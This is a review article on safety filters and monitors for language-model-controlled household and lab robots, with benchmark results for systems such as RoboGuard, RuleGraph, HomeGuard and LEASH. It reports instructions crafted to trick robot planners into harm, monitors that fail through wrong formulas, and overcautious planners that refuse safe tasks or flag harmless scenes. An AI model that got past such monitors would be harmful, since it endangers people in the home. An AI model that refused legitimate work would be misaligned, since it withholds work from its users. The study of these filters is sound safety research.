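A second program rejects the rule if a field is missing or if the program doesn't recognise a substance. Otherwise, it selects a check from a hand-written library and fills in the details. While the robot works, the check compares each proposed action with the contents of the containers, then passes, changes or blocks the action. No language model runs at this stage, so the check is as predictable as a hand-written rule.

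The main result is a drop in unsafe events, from 39.5% of simulated runs with the original Qwen3-8B as the translator to 23.8% with the full trained system. Monitors ran in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show how much safer a robot is with monitors than without them. A simple pattern-matching program did better than the original Qwen3-8B, with unsafe events in 34.2% of runs.

In a more informative test, the researchers replayed 100 scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, and compared monitors built from the model's translations with monitors built from correct ones. The model's monitors caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios and the correct ones caught 54. Translation errors therefore explain 13 of the 29 misses. The other 16 would happen even with perfect translations, because LabGuard has no suitable type of check. For instance, it can't track the heat a chemical reaction releases. The model's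 monitors also raised false alarms in 7 of the 30 safe scenarios, compared with 4 for the correct ones.

The conditions are the hardest field to translate. With rules from an unfamiliar source, the trained model reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time. The monitors often worked anyway, because LabGuard needs only the right constraint type and substances to select a ready-made check. That check looks up the two chemicals in a stored table of incompatible pairs. So LabGuard automates the translation, but people still have to prepare the table and the library of checks.

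All the tests took place in simulation, where the monitors had the true contents of every container. A household version would also lack most of the text from which the rules are written. A laptop's manual may warn against spills, but a plant pot has no manual to warn that it can drain across the desk.

### Robot constitutions

Where there is no manual, a model can generate rules from imagined accidents. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use this method to produce what they call a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that a VLM receives with each request.

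The process starts with an ordinary image of a home or office. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposes a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change. Gemini then writes safe and unsafe instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the unsafe ones. One of these rules is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

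This produces a long list of overlapping rules. The most successful way to combine them was to go through the list and add each rule to the constitution only if it wasn't already covered and raised no ethical conflict. One constitution made this way has 18 rules, including "I should avoid actions that could cause harm, distress, or confusion to humans". Another method, grouping rules by theme and summarising them, turned 765 rules into 306 lines. These are more specific and include a rule against swinging the robot's arm at high speed near a person.

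The researchers also used a language model to search for exceptions to the rules. The model generates a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, then amends the rule to allow for it, and repeats this until it finds no more. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the model adds the idea of minimising harm.

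This resembles McCarthy's argument with the inventive dunce, with a language model supplying both sides. After ten rounds, the rules had become wordy and very general. A rule such as "Minimise harm" covers more situations than a list of exceptions, but only because it leaves the decision to whatever applies it.

To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues asked VLMs whether an instruction in a given situation violated the rules, and compared the answers with people's judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable. With the best generated constitution, the VLMs agreed with people in 84.3% of cases, more often than with human-written constitutions or none. Amending one generated constitution raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

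The human-written constitutions include Asimov's Three Laws, which come from stories about the trouble such laws cause. Outperforming these constitutions is weak evidence that the generated rules would outperform rules a safety engineer might write for a particular home. The generated rules also came from the same process as many of the test questions, although the researchers kept the two sets of images and instructions separate. But the generated rules helped with questions based on hospital injury reports too, which are a different source.

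People can read and edit a constitution before a robot uses it, and Sermanet and colleagues insist that they should. A factory might want its robots to freeze when someone comes near, while a hospital needs them to keep working around people. But no program can test a predicate like "could cause distress", so a VLM has to apply the rules, and the filter no longer guarantees that the same facts produce the same verdict. Even with the best constitution, the VLM's verdicts differed from people's about one time in six.

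### Writing formulas for the current map

A rule written before deployment can't name the objects in a particular room, so RoboGuard adds that detail on site. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it only three general rules: respect people's privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. RoboGuard also receives a list of the robot's actions and the robot's current map, which records places, objects and the routes between them.

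GPT-4o works through the general rules one at a time and writes temporal logic formulas for the map. If the map showed a chemical spill in region 2, one formula might be:

`always (not goto(region_2))`

A program merges the formulas into one automaton, as in the Safety Chip, and checks the planner's proposed plan against it. The program leaves the plan unchanged if it satisfies the formulas and otherwise replaces it with one based on the safety formulas.

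RoboGuard can change the rules during a task. In one test, the robot's map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and the robot was free to explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a formula that stopped the robot from driving into them.

The model that writes the formulas never receives the user's instruction, so the instruction can't directly influence the rules. The tests mainly used instructions designed to trick the planner into causing harm. With the most effective of these, the robot carried out 92.3% of the harmful plans without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The robot still completed all the safe tasks when RoboGuard was on. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful attempts. In one set of simulated tests, 4.3% of the harmful attempts succeeded when GPT-4o reasoned step by step before writing formulas, and 12.8% when it wrote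 them directly.

The paper includes a proof that the robot's final plan always satisfies the safety formulas. The proof doesn't cover whether the formulas are right, as Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge. In October 2026, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, published a striking example of what can go wrong. The planner had received an instruction that would leave an oven running with its door open, and RoboGuard wrote this formula:

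`always (not switchoff(oven))`

The formula forbade the robot to turn the oven off, so RoboGuard let the dangerous plan pass even though it enforced the formula perfectly. In another case, a formula stopped the robot from switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not from unplugging it. A state rule requiring the detector to have power would have covered both actions. Taheri and colleagues attribute every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in their tests to a wrong or incomplete formula.

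An inspector would probably notice that the oven formula is backwards, but in normal use nobody would read it before the robot acted on it. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones presumably make fewer such mistakes, but they still mistranslated many safety rules in the SENTINEL tests.

Crowded rooms add to the difficulty. Ravichandran and colleagues warn that the model will have to reason over larger maps and more rules as environments become more complex, though they expect better models to help. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, and it produces no formula for an object missing from that map.

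### One rule for every knife

Taheri and colleagues' own system, RuleGraph, uses six general principles, including "never create or ignore a hazardous condition in the environment". Before it processes an instruction, a language model applies the principles to the objects on the map and writes rules in ordinary language. If several objects belong to the same family and share a hazard, they get one rule with a variable in it:

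`never touch a person while holding knife_X   (X = 1, 2)`

The model writes this property-level rule on the spot, so a third knife extends the list of values for X without adding a rule. This is a promising way to keep rules from multiplying in crowded rooms, but the experiments don't vary the number of objects, so they don't show whether the model still finds every family when there are hundreds of objects.

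RuleGraph then divides the user's instruction into parts and evaluates each one in the context of the whole. It also checks for parts that are harmless alone but dangerous together. It builds a safe goal from the acceptable parts. For example, if someone asks a robot to tidy the living room, switch on the TV and balance an open bottle on top of it, RuleGraph removes the request about the bottle and keeps the other two.

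Next, the system writes a separate plan for each relevant rule. A simulator rejects plans that are physically impossible, such as picking up a book with full hands, and a language model checks each remaining plan against its rule. The system then merges plans in pairs, checking each merged plan against both sets of rules, until one plan satisfies all the relevant rules. If a plan keeps failing, the system revises the goal or refuses the task.

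To test this, the researchers wrote 97 long instructions, most of which mixed ordinary chores with one harmful request. A correct response does all the chores and omits the harmful request, or refuses completely if the instruction contains nothing harmless. All the systems used GPT-4o. SafePlan, an earlier filter, screens the instruction and then checks the plan against conditions that a language model wrote.

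| System | Harmful result | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 97 of 97 | 0 of 97 |
| One plan, checked by a language model | 14 | 18 |
| RoboGuard | 9 | 16 |
| SafePlan | 5 | 19 |
| RuleGraph with a single plan for all rules | 2 | 65 |
| RuleGraph | 0 | 81 |

Comparing correct responses somewhat favors RuleGraph, because the other filters accept or reject an instruction as a whole. Comparing harmful results is fairer, although a score of zero on 97 instructions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. RuleGraph also completed all 40 tasks in a separate set of harmless instructions, so it wasn't avoiding harm by refusing everything.

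Giving each rule its own plan helped, but most of RuleGraph's advantage remained without it. With one plan for all the rules, RuleGraph still gave 65 correct responses, far more than any other system, so dividing up the instruction probably matters more than the separate plans.

RuleGraph uses a language model to judge whether a plan obeys a rule, so unlike RoboGuard, it can't prove that the final plan satisfies the rules. It also discards any rule that would make an acceptable part of the instruction impossible to carry out. This avoids needless refusals, but if the model wrongly accepts a dangerous part, the system may discard the rule that would have stopped it.

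RuleGraph is also slower than RoboGuard, which writes its formulas with a single call to a language model. For 12 relevant rules, RuleGraph may need 23 plans, one for each rule and 11 for the mergers. Each plan takes at least one call to write and one to check, so 23 plans take at least 46 calls before the robot moves.

### Writing a check for each action

*RoboSafe* writes its rules only after the planner has proposed an action. Its filter has a memory of past cases, each containing an action, the scene, an explanation of why the action was safe or dangerous, and predicates in Python. The memory starts with eight cases that a language model wrote from simulated examples.

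Suppose the planner proposes switching on the microwave. Once a VLM has listed the visible objects, the filter searches its memory for similar cases. It compares the proposed action with the action in each case, and the current scene, instruction and recent steps with the rest of the case:

`score = w × (0.6 × similarity of action + 0.4 × similarity of context)`

The weight w is larger for whichever label, safe or dangerous, is rarer in the memory. Most of what a robot does is harmless, so without the weight, the filter would retrieve too few dangerous cases. The filter retrieves the three cases with the highest scores, and the VLM uses them as examples for writing a new explanation and new predicates. Here, a predicate might test whether the microwave contains anything metal. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the predicates, and the filter blocks the action if any of them finds a hazard.

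For temporal hazards, the VLM reads the instruction at the start of the task and fills in three kinds of template:

- A prerequisite requires one action before another, such as removing a fork from the microwave before switching it on.
- An obligation requires a follow-up within a set number of steps, such as turning the stove off within two steps of turning it on.
- An adjacency rule requires the follow-up to come immediately.

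If the robot breaks one of these rules, the filter inserts the missing action and then resumes the original plan. This gave it an advantage over the other filters on long tasks. The templates come from the instruction, so they may not cover a stove that was already on when the task began.

The paper reports that each step took 0.15 seconds with the filter and 0.13 without it. These times cover verification and carrying out the action. They probably leave out the time the VLM takes to write the predicates, since a call to a large model usually takes much longer than the 0.02-second difference.

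The greatest new risk comes from the filter's memory. After each check, the filter saves the new predicates for reuse if the code ran without an error, but code can run without an error and still test the wrong thing. If the VLM writes a microwave check that looks for forks and ignores foil, the filter will save it, retrieve it the next time someone uses the microwave, and use it as an example for the next check. The researchers write that the generated logic is correct "in most cases", but they describe no step for removing incorrect logic. A person could review the memory from time to time, as with a list of hand-written rules, but the memory would grow with every action.

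An inspector can't approve the rules before the robot enters the house because the rules don't exist yet, but the log is still useful after an accident.

### What a perfect translation leaves out

GUARDEN comes closest to separating the quality of a rule from the quality of its translation, though it judges photographs and advertisements rather than robot actions. Kim, Kwack and colleagues describe it in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (September 2026). The rules come from official texts such as the US Food Code and New York City's building code. A language model breaks each rule into simple statements about an object's state or the relation between two objects, and connects them with "and", "or" and "not". Another model scores each breakdown and sends it back with comments until the breakdown stops improving. To judge an image, the program finds the relevant objects,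 decides which statements are true and computes the verdict.

GUARDEN averaged an F1 score of 78.7 out of 100 across four subject areas. The same VLM scored 51.9 when given the rules as plain text. Scores fell by 27.4% without the reviewing model and by 30.1% when the program couldn't use relations between objects. These results support keeping rules explicit even when a capable model can interpret them.

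Such a system can easily adapt to a new rule. Until 2022, the British advertising code prohibited gambling advertisements that appealed more to children than to adults. The revised code prohibits any strong appeal to children, unless the advertiser has taken steps to limit it. GUARDEN translated both versions, and a casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot passed under the old one and failed under the new one. But GUARDEN would have kept approving the advertisement if the regulator had not recognised the problem and changed the wording.

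Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "coverage is bounded by the completeness of the safety rule". They add that breaking a rule into parts can expose weaknesses that people can then repair.

This limit also applies to RoboGuard and RuleGraph. A principle such as "never create a hazardous condition" covers every hazard, but a program can't enforce it until a model has named the particular hazards in the room. For the desk, the model might write one rule about water and the laptop and another about water and the papers, but none about the plant pot that is already full, so the filter wouldn't stop the robot from making the pot overflow.

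## Filters that judge the camera image directly

Some filters use no explicit rules. Instead, a VLM uses the camera image to classify whether following an instruction would be safe. In the desk example, it could classify the pour as unsafe because the plant pot already looks full, even if nobody has written a rule about full pots.

Filters that judge the camera image directly don't need anyone to write predicates. But the vision-language model still has to detect an object such as a pot among everything else on a desk, so crowded rooms could cause different problems for these filters than for rule-based ones.

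### How HomeGuard reaches a verdict

HomeGuard, which Lu and colleagues published in March 2026, works through a scene in a fixed order. For the instruction to water the plant, it would go as follows:

1. The model checks whether the instruction is openly destructive, and stops there if it is.
2. It finds the objects the robot has to handle, here the mug and the plant. It draws a box around each and describes its state, such as its material or temperature.
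3. It looks for background objects that limit what the robot can safely do, such as the laptop, and boxes and describes those too.
4. It gives a verdict. If the action is unsafe, it also names the hazard and the safety principle that the action would break.

Most objects in the room never get a box, so the final judgement concerns only a few of them.

Lu and colleagues built HomeGuard from Qwen3-VL, an open model, in versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on worked examples of the four steps. Then the model produced several answers to each case, and a program gave each answer points for the right verdict, an explanation close to the correct one, citing the right principle, and boxes that overlapped the correct boxes. Further training made high-scoring answers more likely.

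These are the results on HomeSafe-Bench, the collection of edited photographs on which AgentSpec found 66.67% of the risks:

| Model | Risks found | Risks correctly explained | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 67.58% | 33.20% | 32.62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.04% | 39.41% | 55.15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.45% | 60.98% | 25.23% |
| HomeGuard, 4B | 90.00% | 63.72% | 21.96% |
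| HomeGuard, 8B | 90.98% | 74.90% | 13.14% |

GPT-4o-mini found nearly as many risks as HomeGuard, but it also flagged more than half of the safe scenes.

HomeGuard had some advantages in this test. Its training scenes came from the same editing process as the test scenes, and the same large Qwen model wrote the sample explanations for training and judged the explanations in the test. On other groups' benchmarks, its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is less consistent. HomeGuard found more risks on SafeAgentBench (80.77% against 72.26%), with a similar false alarm rate. On MSSBench, it found fewer risks (77.63% against 85.53%) and raised more than twice as many false alarms.

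A false alarm rate of 13% is still high for a home. If an owner gives the robot 1,000 tasks and 10 are hazardous, HomeGuard would catch about nine of those and block about 130 harmless ones. It would probably block fewer harmless tasks in practice, because the safe scenes in the benchmark closely resemble dangerous ones and most chores don't. HomeGuard also takes about ten seconds to judge a scene, which is acceptable before a chore but too slow to check a moving arm.

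### Finding the objects or knowing the rules

Lu and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter, using the 4B model. In three of the tests they left the model untrained and only added information to its prompt:

| Version | Risks found | Risks correctly explained | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 66.67% | 33.14% | 29.31% |
| With the four steps in the prompt | 70.07% | 43.50% | 23.53% |
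| With the 33 safety principles in the prompt | 71.26% | 47.83% | 35.56% |
| With the correct boxes in the prompt | 84.71% | 51.96% | 22.79% |
| Trained, but with no points for boxes | 90.98% | 50.98% | 42.35% |
| HomeGuard, 4B | 90.00% | 63.72% | 21.96% |

Giving the model boxes around the relevant objects raised its detection of dangers by 18 points, while giving it the written principles added less than 5. The untrained model apparently already had the information to recognize most of these dangers, but missed them because it overlooked the objects. The boxes may exaggerate the effect, since a box around a background object is also a strong hint that the object matters.

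The principles helped the model explain hazards almost as much as the boxes did, but they also made it flag more safe scenes. Training without points for boxes had a similar but larger effect. That version found as many risks as HomeGuard but raised almost twice as many false alarms, so it had probably become more likely to flag any scene without getting better at telling risky scenes from safe ones.

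If the main difficulty is finding the right objects, rule-based filters share it, because their predicates depend on the same objects. Lu and colleagues argue against written rules because there would be too many of them, but their experiment suggests that even a filter with all the right rules would miss many hazards if it checked the wrong parts of the scene.

Background objects are harder to find because the instruction may not mention them, as when it names the plant but not the laptop. Lu and colleagues measured how well the model's boxes overlapped the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. HomeGuard's 8B version scored 0.72 for objects the robot had to handle and 0.56 for background objects. Before training, the same model scored 0.57 and 0.27.

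### Whether clutter still matters

Research on vision-language models (VLMs) in general suggests that clutter makes them less accurate. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) reviews earlier findings that VLMs make more errors as objects get smaller, as irrelevant objects are added, and as the objects share more features. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested three VLMs on finding a target among other shapes, and all three got steadily worse as the other shapes became more similar to the target. By the same logic, a metal bowl should be harder to notice in a cupboard of ceramic bowls than on a shelf of books.

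*Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* reports that, in a similar search task, GPT-4o averaged 0.48 out of 1 across images with various numbers of objects, but only 0.25 on images with 40. Adding visual structure to the images raised the 40-object score to 0.64. GPT-4o is an old model, but the improvement is consistent with HomeGuard's results, since both methods help a model search an image more systematically.

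A VLM filter therefore doesn't need more rules as a scene gains objects, but it still makes more perception errors. HomeSafe-Bench doesn't show how serious this problem is, because its scores average over tidy and crowded scenes. HomeGuard also works from a single flat image. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that depth information could help it judge the clearance between objects or what is hidden behind them, and that it doesn't yet handle hazards from moving people.

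### Scenes that look dangerous and scenes that don't

Choi and colleagues presented EMBGuard, a small VLM filter, in May 2026. Its test set has 329 photographs of real places and includes harmless actions near real hazards, such as moving a power strip away from a plant.

General-purpose VLMs did badly on these photographs. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly judged whether an action was risky 58.4% of the time and flagged 83.3% of the harmless cases as risky. In a smaller sample, people were right 85.6% of the time and GPT-5.1 was right 55.5% of the time.

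The models also tended to report visually striking dangers, such as fire, electricity, slipping and sharp edges, and to miss crushing, contamination and chemical exposure. A filter with this bias might flag a knife lying safely on a counter and miss a chopping board just used for raw chicken. A written hygiene rule avoids this bias if the robot can tell that the board is dirty.

EMBGuard's predictions were more balanced across types of danger, but its 4B version was right only 54.3% of the time. Choi and colleagues also found that the planner chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time when a filter's explanation correctly identified both the hazard and the type of risk, but only 28.4% of the time when both were wrong.

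In August 2026, a different team, Lu, Liu and colleagues, reported nearly the opposite error in *GuardianBench*. They paired each of 1,512 scenes with a safe instruction and an unsafe one. One scene is a living room with a scented candle, a lighter, a coffee table and curtains. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is fine, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. Both instructions come with the same image, so a model can judge both correctly only by connecting each instruction to the right part of the image.

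The researchers tested 16 VLMs but left three Google models out of their main averages because related models had helped to generate the scenes. The other 13, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, judged both instructions correctly in an average of 24.1% of pairs, slightly below the 25% expected from a coin toss for each verdict. They weren't guessing, however, since they gave both instructions the same verdict in 70% of pairs, usually "safe". They approved 88.1% of the safe instructions but caught only 30.1% of the unsafe ones.

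Most of the images are computer-generated, so the researchers also tested the models on 50 real photographs. The average across all 16 models was better, at 49.4% of pairs correct.

Choi's test and GuardianBench used different prompts and mostly different models, which could explain part of the disagreement. Another likely reason is that the models reacted to how dangerous the scene looked. Many of Choi's photographs contain a visible hazard even when the action is harmless, while GuardianBench's scenes look safe until the robot acts. A model that relies mostly on the scene rather than the action would raise false alarms in Choi's test and miss hazards in GuardianBench.

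Lu, Liu and colleagues used a language model to examine the explanations given for the wrong verdicts. In 78.2% of the missed hazards, the explanation left out the crucial detail, such as the curtains. In another 19.3%, it included the detail but not the reason it was dangerous. This agrees with HomeGuard's finding that models more often overlook the object than lack the knowledge.

Training can correct much of this. Training a small Qwen model directly on its final verdicts raised its share of correct pairs from 27.7% to 90.8%. The test pairs were new to the model but came from the same benchmark as the training data, so it might do less well in a real living room.

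### Handing the verdict to a controller

A verdict of "unsafe" isn't enough to determine how a robot arm should move. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to identify the hazard and a conventional controller to avoid it. The VLM receives the image and the task, whereas the language model in Brunke's earlier filter received only the names of objects.

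The VLM first decides whether to reject the task completely, as it should if the task is to put a metal cup in a microwave. Otherwise, it names pairs of objects and the relation to avoid. For moving coffee next to a laptop, the record is:

`(cup, laptop, spill_hazard, avoid_above)`

The five possible relations are above, below, inside, between and collision. A second program finds the laptop's outline in the image, and a depth camera supplies its position. For "above", the system marks the column of air over the laptop, as Brunke's filter does, and smooths it into a risk field. This field is a function that equals 1 at the column's surface and is higher outside it and lower inside. An obstacle-avoidance controller then steers the cup around the column. It checks several points on the cup because the edge could be over the laptop even when the middle is clear of it.

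In three simulated scenes with avoidable hazards, a robot with this system finished safely in 58% to 80% of runs, compared with at most 10% with obstacle avoidance alone. A real robot arm moved the coffee safely in all five attempts and a dripping steak in four out of five.

When GPT-4o was given the image but could answer freely, it rejected 127 of 183 tasks that the robot could have done safely. When it had to choose from the fixed menu of responses, it rejected none of these tasks but still rejected all 96 that were too dangerous.

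Newer models gained less from the menu. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared several of them in a separate test:

| Model | Hazards missed: free answer | Hazards missed: menu | Tasks wrongly rejected: free answer | Tasks wrongly rejected: menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
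| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed almost no hazards without the menu, but it missed almost a quarter of them with it. GPT-6 did well in both cases. These tests covered only a few kinds of tabletop scene, but they suggest that the weak results of older VLMs, including those on GuardianBench, don't reflect what current VLMs can do.

A filter with explicit structure can miss hazards because its controller needs relations it can turn into shapes, and five relations can't express every hazard that a capable model might notice. The researchers give the example of dangers that grow with time or depend on what the robot did earlier.

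### Written rules inside a model-based filter

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) reports the newest tests, in which current models controlled robot arms directly in 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a real arm. In one real task, GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a dummy phone into a bowl of water.

LEASH adds three checks, called gates. The first checks the user's instruction, the second checks each action the planner proposes, and the third runs just before the gripper opens or the robot pours. Each gate sends the camera images to a fast decision model called Jev, which returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The gate blocks anything that scores at or below a threshold. Only the first gate can end the task. If either of the others blocks an action, the planner has to propose something else or stop.

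The planner and the gates all receive the same 13 rules in their prompts. One is "Do not transport open liquid containers over moisture-sensitive objects". Another requires protecting such objects from spills and pouring only into a suitable, clear place. Together they arguably cover all three hazards on the desk: the laptop, the papers and the full pot. The model interprets "moisture-sensitive", so no programmer has to define it.

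A run counted as harmful if it caused damage or probably would have done so without intervention:

| Planner | Harmful runs, simulation | With LEASH | Harmful runs, real arm | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0.0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
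| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Every planner completed more tasks safely with LEASH than without it, so its safety gains didn't come from stopping the robot from working. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, LEASH lengthened simulated runs by less than 2% on average.

The largest share of GPT-6 Astra's harmful runs came from tasks with a safe goal but an unsafe obvious method, such as when a laptop lay between the cup and its coaster. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 31.7% of these runs without LEASH and in none with it. These tasks pose the kind of contextual risk that HomeGuard targets, but their scenes contain far fewer objects than a real kitchen.

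Much of the improvement with LEASH probably comes from the written rules. Jev blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, and the two stronger GPT planners refused the rest themselves. Planners without LEASH didn't receive the rules, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test the rules and the gates separately, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, adding written principles to a 4B model's prompt did little to improve detection, but a much more capable model may be better at applying such rules to images.

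The rules also resemble the benchmark's tasks, since both cover medication limits, allergies, items for children and what goes into a heating appliance. AgentSpec's 12 household rules did perfectly under similar conditions but much worse in other researchers' tests. There were also only 13 runs, so even with no harm in any of them, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 20%.

The planners were sometimes too cautious. On the real robot arm, the four better ones never managed to move a cleaver around a mannequin's hand or place a small knife beside it. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started the task at once. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the models have built-in rules about people, which an outside engineer can't read or adjust.

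### What explicit rules still provide

A rule-based filter is guaranteed to block any violation of its rules if its facts are right. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states that people have to express harms as requirements a program can check before a filter can ensure safety. HomeGuard has no such requirements, so its 91% is a result on one set of scenes rather than a guarantee.

A filter's catch and approval rates can change a lot from one set of images to another. Gemini 3 Pro was permissive on GuardianBench's generated images, catching 39.3% of the unsafe instructions and approving 92.5% of the safe ones. It was much stricter on the 50 real photographs, where it caught 84% of the unsafe instructions but approved only 58% of the safe ones.

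In a home, though, a rule-based filter usually gets its facts from a VLM too. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) argues that a robot shouldn't treat a safety-critical relation as true just because a VLM rates it as plausible. This applies both to a predicate such as "the mug is above the laptop" and to a verdict on the whole scene. But engineers can test a predicate separately, or replace the VLM's answer with a measurement from a depth camera.

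These filters are also harder to inspect. HomeGuard's boxes usefully record which objects it considered, but an inspector can't read its rules before it enters the house, because training has absorbed its 33 principles into the model. One principle warns against keeping many potted plants in a bedroom because they give off carbon dioxide at night. The amount is tiny, and anyone could delete that line from a written list, but removing it from HomeGuard would require retraining the model. LEASH's rules, by contrast, fit on a page, but its gates return only a score, so after an accident investigators would know that a gate had approved the action but not why.

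A VLM may also give different answers to the same input. Choi and colleagues report a spread with each score, usually of one or two percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on one set was 61.4% plus or minus 5.1. Lu, Liu and colleagues limited this variation by having each model always choose its most probable next word, but they don't claim that their results would hold with a different prompt. Replacing the model also changes the verdicts. Zhu and colleagues present easy replacement as an advantage of LEASH, and it is one if someone repeats the safety tests after each change.

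A robot can run both kinds of filter and stop if either raises an alarm. Suppose the microwave rule catches 73% of cases, as in the earlier estimate, and a VLM catches 91%. If their errors were independent, the two together would catch about 98%. In practice they would catch fewer, because neither can detect a fork that a plate hides from the camera. The robot would also stop for false alarms from either filter.
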